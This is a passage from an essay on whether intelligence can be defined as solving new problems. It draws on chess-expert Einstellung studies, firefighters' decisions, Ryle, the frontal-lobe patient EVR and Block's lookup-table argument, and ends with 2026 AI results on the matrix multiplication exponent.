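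A better reply is that the officer still had something to find. His method required the tanks to be cool before he switched to foam, but he had to work out when these tanks were cool enough. He judged that from the steam and heat waves coming off them, so he found a new answer by a familiar method, as the desert ant does. Typing a password leaves nothing to work out, so we can call the officer intelligent without calling the typist intelligent.

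Many simpler habits also leave something to work out. A man buttering toast presses harder when the butter is cold. If any adjustment to circumstances counts as finding a solution, then buttering toast takes intelligence. We therefore need to know how new a problem has to be for solving it to count as intelligence.

### How new a problem must be

Lightner Witmer, who founded one of the first psychological clinics, wrote in *Intelligence* (1922) that intelligence is the ability to solve a new problem. He contrasted the new and varied things people do on their own initiative with the familiar effects of established habits. An old problem can still be new in his sense if the person or group facing it doesn't know how to solve it.

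Witmer also proposed measuring newness by comparing the number of people in a group who solve a problem with the number who fail. His clinic used a board with eleven holes, into which children had to fit the matching blocks. No two-year-old had ever passed. About 25% of three-year-olds passed, no more than 50% of four-year-olds, and nearly all six-year-olds. The odds against a three-year-old are therefore three to one, and one who succeeds displays intelligence, while a six-year-old who succeeds displays little because nearly all of them can do it. Witmer was also wary of people who made too few errors, presumably because they might have already known the answer. A chess master who instantly sees the right move would look suspicious by this standard.

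Witmer believed that training makes people more efficient but not more intelligent. If so, the ability to solve new problems might matter less among highly trained people. In *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) analyzed 19 studies of 1,779 people. One of the abilities they examined was fluid reasoning, which they define in nearly Witmer's words as the ability to solve novel problems and adapt to new situations. Its correlation with chess skill was 0.24, accounting for about 6% of the differences in skill. The correlation was weaker in adults (0.11) than in young players (0.32), and weaker in ranked players (0.14) than in unranked ones (0.32).

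We would expect this if players gradually came to use knowledge of chess where beginners have to reason. But part of the pattern may arise because ranked players differ less from each other, both in skill and in reasoning, which would lower the correlation even if reasoning mattered just as much to them. We also can't learn much from a weak correlation about what a player does during a game. Two grandmasters who reason equally well could both rely heavily on reasoning, and the difference between their results would still come from something else.

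A more basic flaw in Witmer's measure is that it equates difficulty with newness. A three-year-old who has the same board at home may fit the blocks from habit, and a six-year-old who has never seen one may solve it easily. The result also depends on the comparison group. A checkmate that few club players can find may be routine for masters, so a master who plays it succeeds against long odds when compared with club players, but not when compared with other masters.

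It seems better to compare the problem with what this solver already knows how to do. If her usual routine would work unchanged, the problem isn't new to her, and the more she would have to change it, the newer the problem is. By this test, a password is not a new problem, and cold butter is hardly one. The fire at the chemical plant was partly new, since applying water for a fixed number of minutes would not have worked, and the rescue from the highway sign was mostly new, since the lieutenant had to reject his two standard methods. However, this test doesn't cover cases in which the usual routine works well but a better method exists.

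### When the familiar answer gets in the way

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, asked chess players for the shortest way to win from a position that had two forced checkmates. One was the smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which a player gives up the queen to trap the enemy king behind its own pieces. It took five moves, while the other, less familiar mate took three. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A separate group of weaker players saw only this second version.

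| Players | Found the shorter mate when the familiar one was available | Found it when the familiar one was not |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 100% | – |
| International Masters (6) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters (11) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A club players (8) | – | 63% |
| Class B club players (8) | – | 13% |
| Class C club players (8) | – | 0% |

All the experts could find the shorter mate, but many missed it when the smothered mate was also available. In that case, Masters did about as well as Class B players did without the smothered mate, and Candidate Masters did no better than Class C players. That is a drop of about three standard deviations in skill, and a player that much weaker would almost never win a game against the stronger one. Twelve other experts who were shown both solutions badly underestimated the effect, predicting that 74% of Masters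 and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one.

The players who missed the shorter solution had tried to improve on their first idea. They said they were looking for something shorter, and spent about eight or nine seconds searching. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes a further experiment that tracked the eye movements of Candidate Masters. While these players believed they were searching for alternatives, their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. The good idea they already had directed their attention to whatever fitted it.

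So recognition can provide a solution and then make it harder to improve on it. The lieutenant on the overpass may have had similar trouble. He kept thinking of rescue equipment, so he missed the simplest use of the rope he already had. But in Sheridan and Reingold's *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2013), all of the experts avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. The risk of missing a better solution seems greatest when the first idea works, because nothing goes wrong to warn the player.

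All six Grandmasters saw the smothered mate first, like everyone else, and then found the shorter mate after a median of only seven seconds. The results don't show that they did this by giving up recognition and starting to think. Bilalić and his colleagues suggest that they knew the less familiar pattern well enough for it to come to mind in that time. If so, they improved on one recognised answer by recognising another. Six players are also too few to show that Grandmasters always find the shorter mate. The researchers fitted a curve to all the experts' results and estimated that an average Grandmaster had only a 64% chance of finding it.

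### Care without a prior act of thinking

The argument so far has assumed that any intelligence an expert exercises must lie in a mental step before the action, in which the expert finds the answer. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle rejected this assumption in his 1945 address "Knowing How and Knowing That". He argued that people exercise intelligence directly in what they do, in some practical activities as much as in theoretical ones.

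Ryle's best-known argument is a regress. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers what to do. People can also do this considering well or badly. They may consider an irrelevant rule, or apply the right rule stupidly. If intelligent considering also requires an earlier act of considering, that act requires another, and nobody could ever begin. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* points out, people make mistakes even in calculating and following a recipe, and improve with practice, so the explanation of intelligence can't stop at these activities.

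Some philosophers have replied that a person can use knowledge without first considering it. Carl Ginet's example was someone who knows that turning the knob and pushing will open a door, and who acts on that knowledge without putting it into words. This reply may save the view that skill consists of knowing facts, but philosophers who give it accept that an intelligent action doesn't need a separate act of thinking before it.

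In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle distinguishes skill, an intelligent practice in which earlier performances change later ones, from mere habit, in which each performance copies the ones before it. He describes a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark in a high wind. The mountaineer doesn't plan each step, but he is ready for emergencies, tests his footing, tends not to repeat his mistakes, and keeps and improves any new trick that works.

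This fits one of the fire incidents well. A captain and his crew were spraying water on flames in a house, but the water did not have its usual effect. The room was also unusually hot and quiet. The captain did not know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards a floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, while Klein and his colleagues thought he had noticed that the fire was not responding to water as fires normally do. He had not solved the problem of where the fire was, but he was paying attention to whether his method was working, and he gave it up when it wasn't.

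Ryle's account gives a good reason to treat the chemical plant officer differently from someone typing a password, even if the officer doesn't reason anything out. It also means we can't always recognise intelligence from a single flawless performance. Two pianists might play a piece identically, though one could adjust to a sticking key and the other could only repeat what she has drilled. To tell them apart, we need to know what they would do if something went wrong.

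Ryle's standard is still rather generous. A good typist notices her errors, corrects them and makes fewer next month, so by this standard she types with some intelligence. That seems right if intelligence comes in degrees. A thermostat also corrects the temperature of a room, but Ryle's account can exclude it because it doesn't get better at doing so. The proposed definition could include Ryle's cases if "improve" covered improving a performance while it is going on. But the mountaineer may have no mistakes to correct, and being ready to correct them is not an improvement.

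### Whether experts think as they act

Even if intelligent action doesn't need thought beforehand, it might need thought while it is happening. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that most expert performance needs such thought. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart describe beginners as following learned rules and experts as responding directly to the situation. In their view, experts neither solve problems nor make decisions when things are going normally. If they are right, the proposed definition gives the wrong account of expertise, because it requires a problem and the expert usually has none.

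The brothers tested this on the chess master Julio Kaplan. He had to play at about five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second, and he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that he could play well without much conscious calculation. But the test involved only one player, and he might have beaten his weaker opponent more easily if he hadn't been adding.

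Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts often think about what they are doing and perform better as a result. In one set of experiments that challenges her view, experienced golfers putted worse when they had to monitor their swing than when they had to listen for a particular tone. Montero replies that such experiments make people attend to things they would normally ignore. A golfer who has to announce the exact moment her swing ends is thinking about her action, but not in a way any golfer would choose. She may still benefit from thinking about the slope of the green.

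Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain defend a position between these two in *Cognition in Skilled Action* (2016). They argue that thought and automatic processes normally work together, and that thought mainly handles strategy while automatic processes mainly carry it out. A cyclist on a steep, rocky path can leave her balance to habit while thinking about which side of the next boulder to take. She has to pay more attention as the path gets harder.

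The evidence from chess and firefighting fits this middle position best. Thinking contributes something, because grandmasters blunder more often when they have less time, and the lieutenant had a reason to imagine each piece of equipment in use. But fire officers made many good decisions in under a minute without considering a second option, so not every good decision needs deliberation. Dreyfus could accept much of this, since he allowed that experts deliberate when a situation is unfamiliar or when they have time to question their intuitions. He still disagrees with Christensen and his co-authors about ordinary cases, where they expect some thought and he does not.

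The proposed definition doesn't require anyone to be conscious of applying a faculty, so it could include an expert who responds at once, as long as a goal guides the response. Dreyfus would object to calling this problem solving, but the officer at the chemical plant would have acted differently if he had been trying to save the building next door.

### Strength, dexterity and touch

Skilled people also rely on their bodies, so Chen's example of the person inside a powerful robot is relevant again. Anyone who defends the proposed definition but excludes strength from the faculties still has to explain why.

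The requirement that a faculty can serve different ends ruled out the growth of a slime mould's tubes, but it doesn't rule out a strong arm, which a person can use to lift a child, open a jar or break down a door.

The difference seems to be in what the power contributes. In Simon and Newell's terms, the robot adds moves to the problem space of the person inside it, such as lifting a car off an injured driver. But it doesn't help the person see that lifting the car is a good idea, or choose between lifting it and cutting off its roof. Memory, perception and reasoning do help with such choices. We could therefore limit faculties to powers that help someone discover or judge a solution, and leave out those that only make more solutions possible. Under this rule, great strength often means that a person needs less intelligence. For example, a lieutenant in Chen's robot might have just picked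 the woman up.

Dexterity is harder to classify because it combines several abilities. A surgeon needs steady hands, and steadiness, like strength, mainly makes more things possible. But she also finds out what to do by feeling how firmly the tissue resists and adjusting her pressure. Chen's robot is extremely precise as well as strong. If it only follows the person's movements more exactly, it resembles a steady hand. But if it senses the material and determines how hard to press, it does some of the work we credit to the surgeon, and the person and the robot together may be more intelligent than the person alone.

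The fire officers relied on touch in a similar way. At a fire in a plastics factory, firefighters on the roof reported that it felt spongy. Their commander went up to check, because any roof can feel spongy to someone without much experience. He decided that this one really was spongy, ordered everyone off, and concluded that the fire was bigger than he had thought and probably right underneath them. Klein and his colleagues thought that people could learn to tell the difference only by walking on both kinds of roof. The commander used the feeling in his feet to learn where the fire was, so it would be strange to deny that this was a faculty merely because it was bodily.

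## Choosing the problem: art students and a patient with frontal lobe damage

A fire officer is given a fire to put out and a chess player is given a game to win, but painters and scientists often have to choose what to work on before they have a problem to solve. So does anyone planning a week, on a smaller scale. The proposed definition starts from a problem, so it isn't clear whether choosing one counts as intelligence under it.

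### Twenty-seven objects and an empty table

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi distinguished presented problems from discovered ones. The solver knows at the start what a presented problem is, how to tackle it and what would count as a solution, but has to work all of this out for a discovered problem. They called noticing, choosing or framing a problem "problem finding", and tried to observe artists doing it. *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014) reprints their 1971 report.

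They invited 31 male students from a leading American art school, one at a time, into a studio with two tables. One table held 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book, a velvet hat, a gear shift and a lens. Each student arranged whichever objects he liked on the other table and drew them until he thought the drawing was finished. An observer took notes and photographs. Afterwards, 23 of the students said this differed little, if at all, from the way they usually worked.

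The researchers scored problem finding before the drawing began in three ways. They counted the objects a student handled. They scored unusual choices higher, so the lens, which the fewest students picked, earned the most and the book the least. They also scored how he treated the objects. He earned one point for just moving them to the second table, and more for feeling their weight or texture or experimenting with them, for example by folding the hat into different shapes. His total depended on how many of these scores were above the group's median.

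Five well-known artists and critics then rated the drawings without knowing who had made each one. The problem-finding total correlated at 0.54 with originality and 0.40 with overall aesthetic value. Its correlation with craftsmanship was only 0.28, too weak to rule out chance. We would expect this pattern if finding a good visual problem takes something other than skill in drawing.

With only 31 students, though, a correlation of 0.54 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.75. Individual critics' ratings of originality agreed at only 0.31, although the combined rating was more reliable. Some of the scores also came close to measuring the originality of the drawing, since a student who chose the lens was likely to produce a drawing that stood out from the other 30. The researchers warned that handling many objects doesn't cause originality, and that critics in another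 century might not have valued originality so highly.

Finding a problem is also hard to separate from solving it in this study. Originality correlated most strongly (0.61) with a score for changes that students made while drawing, such as moving an object to a different part of the picture or adding something that wasn't on the table. When a student adds an imaginary figure halfway through a drawing, the same strokes change the problem and produce part of the solution. Deciding late didn't seem to help by itself, because how late the composition took shape was almost uncorrelated with originality (0.08).

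The researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation. Sawyer writes in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that those who had worked in a problem-finding way were far more successful by measures such as gallery shows and sales. Eight of the 11 who had done the least problem finding had left art altogether. Sawyer, a former student of Csikszentmihalyi, also says that each student had only an hour to draw, but according to the 1971 report there was no time limit.

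Twenty years after the first phase, the researchers contacted 64 of the 281 students in their wider study. Only a handful had achieved some success as artists, and they were more sociable, practical and career-driven than their classmates. The aloof, unconventional students whom teachers had considered very original tended to disappear from the art scene. So a career in art depends on much besides finding good visual problems. Some of those who left may also have found better problems to work on elsewhere.

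### Is finding a problem a problem?

Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote in 1938 that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it, which may take only mathematical or experimental skill. Csikszentmihalyi went further and suggested that the two might require different, even opposite, ways of thinking. As an example, he said that few brilliant graduate students, after 17 years of training in solving problems, ever identify an important new one for a thesis. He admitted that there was little hard evidence. But if he is right, a definition that mentions only solutions leaves out a large part of intelligence. Researchers have begun to test this part in AI systems by asking them to judge research proposals.

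Herbert Simon thought that ordinary problem solving covered this too, and he and two colleagues defended that view in *Scientific discovery as problem solving*. Their program BACON searched tables of data for regularities and rediscovered several scientific laws. Csikszentmihalyi objected that the programmers had given it data they already knew contained a regularity, along with the means to describe it. He said that a reasonably bright high school student could eventually do as well with the same help, and that nobody would call the student creative.

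Simon's case rests on more than BACON. Reed (2015), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, discusses Simon's 1973 claim that the account of puzzles also covers open-ended tasks, such as designing a house. An architect begins with no definite test for a finished design, and a problem space for the task would have to include every kind of structure she might consider. Simon thought this differed from a puzzle only in degree. Once she settles on a budget and a number of bedrooms, for instance, she has a narrower problem and a clearer test. An art student who puts the hat and the lens on the second table narrows his problem in much the same way.

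A defender of the proposed definition can therefore reply that "find a good problem" is itself a problem. A graduate student without a thesis topic wants one and has no ready way to get it, which is all the strict reading requires. She can think of several candidates, compare them and keep the best. Even the art students had a problem before they chose any objects, because they had agreed to make a drawing and had to decide what to draw.

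If the search for a thesis topic counts as a problem, the word could end up covering everything. *Problem Solving*, a textbook chapter, defines a problem as any situation that differs from a desired goal, and accepts that every aspect of human or animal life then counts as one. But the defender can use a narrower definition that includes the search for a topic and still excludes a good deal. For example, a man typing his password has no problem, because he already knows how to log in, and neither does a woman humming on her way home, because she isn't trying to reach any state that she can't already reach.

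The reply works less well for people who notice a problem without looking for one. In 1928, Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould on an old laboratory dish had killed the bacteria around it, which led to the discovery of penicillin. Csikszentmihalyi asked why Fleming bothered to inspect leftover dishes when thousands of equally well-trained investigators didn't. Simon answered that Fleming followed a general rule of staying alert for anything that violated his expectations. If we count finding something surprising as a standing problem, then a pedestrian who turns her head at a loud bang has solved it too, which makes the word "problem" too broad.

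There is also a regress here, similar to Ryle's. If people could get a problem only by first solving the problem of finding one, nobody could ever start, so some problems must come to people in another way. That way need not involve intelligence, since people get a problem from hunger without using any. But Fleming needed knowledge and attention to see that the dish was worth a second look. It seems better to accept that noticing a problem can be intelligent without being a solution to anything.

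### Patient EVR

In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who could solve almost any problem they gave him but could no longer manage his own life. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour and tissue it had damaged in both frontal lobes. The damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region on the underside and inner surface of these lobes.

EVR had been a good husband and father with a responsible job in business. Damasio recounts in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that after the operation EVR needed prompting to get going in the morning. If he had to sort a client's documents, he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to arrange them by date, by size or by relevance to the case. Or he might stop sorting and spend the day carefully reading one of them. He lost that job and then several others. He ignored his friends' warnings, put all his savings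 into a business with a disreputable partner, and went bankrupt. His marriage ended in divorce, and so did a brief second one. He couldn't get disability benefits at first, because several professionals had declared that his mental faculties were intact.

The tests seemed to support them. His IQ was in the superior range, and he was average or better on every part of a standard intelligence test. He also passed tests that usually detect damage to the frontal lobes. In one, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to notice when the examiner changes the rule. Many patients with frontal damage stick to the old rule, but EVR completed six rounds in 70 sorts. He could hold information in mind while counting backwards, and he made sensible estimates of things like the number of giraffes in New York City.

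Jeffrey Saver and Damasio then tested whether he still understood social situations. They published the results in 1991.

| What he had to do | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Think of ways out of an awkward situation | Someone has broken a spouse's flower pot and wants to prevent a quarrel | As many relevant solutions as the comparison group |
| Describe how a tempting situation might develop | A bank teller hands over too much money | Considered consequences more often than the comparison group |
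| Work out the steps to a social goal | Someone moves to a new neighbourhood and ends up with many good friends | No difficulty |
| Predict what happens next | Choose the likeliest of three cartoons, 30 times | Same as the comparison group |
| Resolve a moral dilemma and justify the answer | Should a man steal a drug to save his wife's life? | Between stages 4 and 5 on a five-stage scale |

The last result is very good, since only about 11% of middle-class American men reach the fifth stage by the age of 36. But after one session in which he had produced many workable options, EVR smiled and said, "I still wouldn't know what to do!" Damasio thought the tests had missed this difficulty because most of them asked EVR for options without making him choose one. In daily life he had to choose, and each choice changed the situation and required another.

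### What the damage took away

Damasio thought EVR had lost the feelings that people need in order to choose. EVR talked about his own ruin without distress. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people injured in accidents, he said that such subjects had once stirred strong emotions in him but no longer did. Damasio used the term somatic markers for the body's reactions to past rewards and punishments. He proposed that they normally help people choose by making some options feel good or bad, and that without them every option seems much like the others.

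His team tested the idea with a card game. Players draw from four decks, two that make money in the long run and two that lose it. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks, and they begin to sweat slightly before they draw from a bad one. Patients with damage like EVR's don't have this reaction and keep choosing the bad decks.

Critics have questioned whether the sweating guides the choice. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked healthy players more detailed questions and found that those choosing well usually knew which decks were better, so they could have been acting on this knowledge without help from their bodies. The evidence that these patients feel less is also mixed. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) cites several studies that found weaker emotional reactions, but also one in which patients responded normally when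 researchers put them in different moods, and another in which they felt normal regret after losing a gamble.

One rival explanation, proposed in *Impaired social response reversal* (2000), is that such patients have trouble changing their behaviour when other people react badly to it. Another is that they can't imagine the future well. They may also have lost some of the social understanding that EVR seemed to keep. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) reports that 20 patients with damage in this region were worse than healthy people at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion, while nine patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes were not.

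The explanation that seems to fit EVR best is that he could no longer keep track of how much each option was worth to him. Schneider and Koenigs describe patients with less consistent preferences, who may prefer one thing to a second and the second to a third, but then choose the third over the first. In another experiment, patients kept choosing foods they had already eaten their fill of. Someone with this problem could easily spend an afternoon comparing ways to sort documents. This explanation could be right even if Damasio was wrong about signals from the body.

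But EVR may not be typical. In later studies, groups of patients with similar damage were worse than other people at coming up with workable options, for instance when searching for an apartment or when they couldn't pay a restaurant bill. So we can't assume that such damage always spares the ability to find solutions and affects only the choice between them.

### Was he still intelligent?

One answer is that EVR's intelligence was intact and he had lost what the psychologist Keith Stanovich calls "rationality". In *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009), Stanovich uses "intelligence" for roughly the abilities that IQ tests measure, and "rationality" for having beliefs that fit the evidence and acting in ways that achieve one's goals. A person can be very intelligent in this sense without being very rational.

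Stanovich illustrates the difference with a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't, but we don't know whether Anne is. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married then she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried then Jack is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, though most can work through both possibilities when told to. According to Stanovich, people with high IQs are only slightly more likely than others to do so without being told.

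In these terms, EVR kept his intelligence and lost much of his rationality, which matches the way people talked about him, as an intelligent man who did foolish things. But some of what Stanovich calls rationality counts as intelligence under the proposed definition, which requires people to apply their faculties. Someone who never considers both possibilities about Anne hasn't applied their faculties very well, even if they could have solved the problem with a hint.

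A second answer is that intelligence includes weighing goals, so EVR had lost some of it. The psychologist Robert Sternberg's definition, which ties intelligence to success in life, supports this view. But the view can easily be taken too far. Csikszentmihalyi argued that it would be unreasonable to work on a bomb that could destroy the planet, however rational the steps in making it. He may well be right, but it would be odd to call the bomb's designers unintelligent. Judging whether a goal is worth pursuing seems to be at least partly a matter of wisdom or morality.

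At work, EVR lost sight of why he was sorting documents while he compared ways of sorting them. The purpose was plain enough, so his trouble was more basic than a bad choice of goals. Deciding which option best serves a purpose is already part of improving a solution in the strict sense, so we can say EVR did this badly without including good values in intelligence.

Because the definition requires applying faculties, a third possible answer is that EVR had all his faculties but failed to apply them. A clever student who can't be bothered to study also fails to apply his, but he could study if he wanted to, and the sleeping mathematician will think again when she wakes. EVR's condition was permanent, and advice and warnings made no difference. If someone can never apply his faculties in a large part of his life, it seems more accurate to say that he lacks an ability. Burnell and colleagues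 count planning and other executive functions as faculties, and by that standard EVR had lost part of one.

He could still find solutions when someone else decided what would count as one. In Saver's tasks, he got credit for any relevant idea about the flower pot. At the office, nobody told him how good a sorting method had to be before he should stop comparing methods and start sorting. He had to decide that himself, as the art students had to decide what they wanted from a drawing. On the proposed definition, he was about as intelligent as ever in the laboratory and much less so at work. Both can be true if a person's intelligence can vary from one setting to another, rather than being a single fixed quantity.

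### Getting a joke, grasping a proof

Some intelligent thinking doesn't seem to involve solving a problem. A man orders a pizza, and the waiter asks whether to cut it into six slices or eight. "Six," says the man, "I could never eat eight." A listener who gets the joke has understood something, but she was only trying to follow the story.

The psychologist Jerry Suls nevertheless described getting a joke as a form of problem solving in 1972. In his account, the punchline conflicts with what the listener expected, and she looks for a rule that makes sense of it. Here, the man's reply puzzles her until she sees that he has confused the number of slices with the amount of pizza. She has closed a gap of sorts by herself. But people also have to work out what "it" refers to in most of the sentences they hear, and they do so without noticing. If any momentary gap in understanding is a problem,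 then following a conversation means solving hundreds of problems an hour, and this definition is as broad as the textbook's, on which everything in life is a problem.

Understanding a proof is a better test, because it clearly can take intelligence. For example, adding up the odd numbers from 1 always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A student can check this with algebra. The odd number after the first *n* is 2*n* + 1, so if the first *n* add up to *n*², the first *n* + 1 add up to *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². She may accept every step and still not see why odd numbers are related to squares.

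Then someone shows her nine dots in a three-by-three square. To make it four by four, she has to add three dots along one side, three along the bottom and one in the corner, seven in all. Each larger square needs the next odd number of dots, and now she sees why the pattern never fails.

She hasn't found a solution in the usual sense, since the proof was complete before she saw the dots and somebody else thought of the picture. A defender can reply that she had a different problem, to see why the result holds. We can test whether she has solved it by asking her to adapt the picture to the even numbers, where 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 makes a four-by-five rectangle. She should be able to do this if she understands the picture, while someone who has only memorised the algebra might not know where to begin.

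This works for a student who struggles. But suppose her friend glances at the dots and understands the proof at once, before wondering about anything. On the strict reading, the friend never had a problem, so only the slower student counts as having shown intelligence. If we instead define intelligence as an ability, the friend can qualify because of the other problems she could solve. That correctly counts her as intelligent, but it still doesn't count her understanding of the proof as an exercise of intelligence, which it surely was.

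## Machines: a giant lookup table and the AI systems of 2026

Someone who grasps a proof at once may show intelligence without solving a problem. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described the reverse, an imaginary machine that can answer anything people ask it but has no intelligence. Computers could barely hold a conversation then. AI systems now hold conversations routinely, and in 2026 they also settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. If these systems work like Block's machine, their answers don't show that they are intelligent.

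### Every conversation in a table

Block argued against a definition of intelligence that grew out of Alan Turing's 1950 test. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block first improved the definition to say that intelligence (at least in conversation) is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

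He then described a machine with this capacity. The number of different conversations that people could type in an hour is limited. A huge team of programmers lists all those in which the second speaker makes sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine does the same with the three sentences so far and prints a fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

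Every reply is sensible, but Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. Block compared the machine to a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves come from the grandmasters' intelligence, so they are no evidence of his own.

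Nobody could build the machine. Block starts from an estimate that English has 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation has perhaps 100 sentences, which allows (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations. A smaller version stores one reply to each thing the judge could say at each point. Its size depends only on the judge's 50 sentences, but it still needs about 10^750 replies. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could hold one reply, there would be too few atoms by the judge's sixth remark.

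The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defended behavioural tests in 2007 by arguing that no such lookup table could fit in the universe, so a machine that passes a long enough test must work in some other way, and passing is still excellent evidence of intelligence. Simon and Newell thought the whole task of intelligence was to stop searches from growing exponentially, and one could add that condition to the definition. Block replied that he needed only a logically possible machine, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also pointed out that anyone who adds a condition about how the search works has accepted his conclusion that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the machine. Shieber and Block can both be right, since a test can be good evidence for something without defining it.

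In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, disqualifies it. The behaviour does have gaps. If the judge mentions this morning's news, for example, the machine can only print something a programmer wrote earlier. But Block had already answered a similar objection. An intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either, and the programmers could in principle list responses to everything a robot might see and hear. If they did, the robot would behave just like a person, and we would have to look inside it to find anything wrong.

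### What the table lacks

Block's machine counts as intelligent if intelligence is defined as the ability to solve problems, judged by results alone. When the judge describes the three-disc Tower of Hanoi and asks for the shortest solution, the machine prints the seven moves.

The proposed definition gives two reasons to exclude the lookup table. The machine doesn't find the seven moves, because they were already in the table when the conversation began. It probably doesn't apply any faculties either. The table is a kind of memory, but the machine can only match the conversation so far against its entries. If the judge asks about stacking plates instead of discs, the entries about discs are no help, and the machine can answer only if a programmer listed that conversation too.

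So a functional definition can ignore what a system is made of without being behavioural, because it can still consider how the system gets from the question to the answer. Block thought it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians were intelligent just because they processed information differently from us. He also expected that if engineers ever built an intelligent machine, they would do it by giving it general mechanisms for learning and solving problems. The machine's intelligence would then be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even if her parents did a great deal to produce it.

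Block is less convincing about another imaginary machine, a computer that predicts what a particular philosopher would type by calculating the path of every particle in her body. He thinks it isn't intelligent either, because it is calculating paths and not doing philosophy. But something in the simulation functions as her memory and reasoning, and it produces answers nobody wrote down beforehand. On the proposed definition, the computer, or at least the person it simulates, seems intelligent.

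### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Real AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, so it is often hard to tell whether an answer they give was already in that writing. This problem doesn't arise when nobody knew the answer beforehand, as with a famous question about multiplying matrices.

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Suppose one matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a second has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). To get the top left entry of their product, we multiply each number in the first row of the first matrix by the matching number in the first column of the second, then add the results. This gives 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The other entries are 22, 43 and 50. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the whole product takes eight.

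Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Volker Strassen apparently set out in 1969 to prove that nobody could do it with fewer than eight, and then discovered how to do it with seven. In this example his seven products are:

1. (1 + 4) × (5 + 8) = 65
2. (3 + 4) × 5 = 35
3. 1 × (6 − 8) = −2
4. 4 × (7 − 5) = 8
5. (1 + 2) × 8 = 24
6. (3 − 1) × (5 + 6) = 22
7. (2 − 4) × (7 + 8) = −30

Adding and subtracting these gives the four entries: 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, −2 + 24 = 22, 35 + 8 = 43, and 65 − 35 − 2 + 22 = 50.

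The saving grows with the size of the matrices. A four-by-four matrix is a two-by-two arrangement of two-by-two blocks, so Strassen's method needs 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Each doubling of the size multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. Since 8 is 2^3 and 7 is about 2^2.807, the work for matrices with n rows grows like n^3 with the ordinary method and n^2.807 with Strassen's. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that methods can reach or approach arbitrarily closely. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n^2 entries and every method must produce them all.

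Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists the records, of which these are the main ones.

| Date | Whose result | Exponent at most | Doubling the size multiplies the work by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | The ordinary method | 3 | 8 |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 | 7 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 | 5.19 |
| 2024 | Alman and five colleagues | 2.371339 | 5.17 |
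| August 2026 | Google DeepMind's AI-based optimiser | 2.371177 | 5.17 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's model | 2.25 | 4.76 |

In the 34 years after 1990, people lowered the exponent by less than 0.005. OpenAI's model then lowered it by more than 0.12, to 9/4. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the model's proof was only 13 pages long and combined several known tools in a way that nobody had used to bound the exponent. The proof joined a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s to facts about multiplying polynomials.

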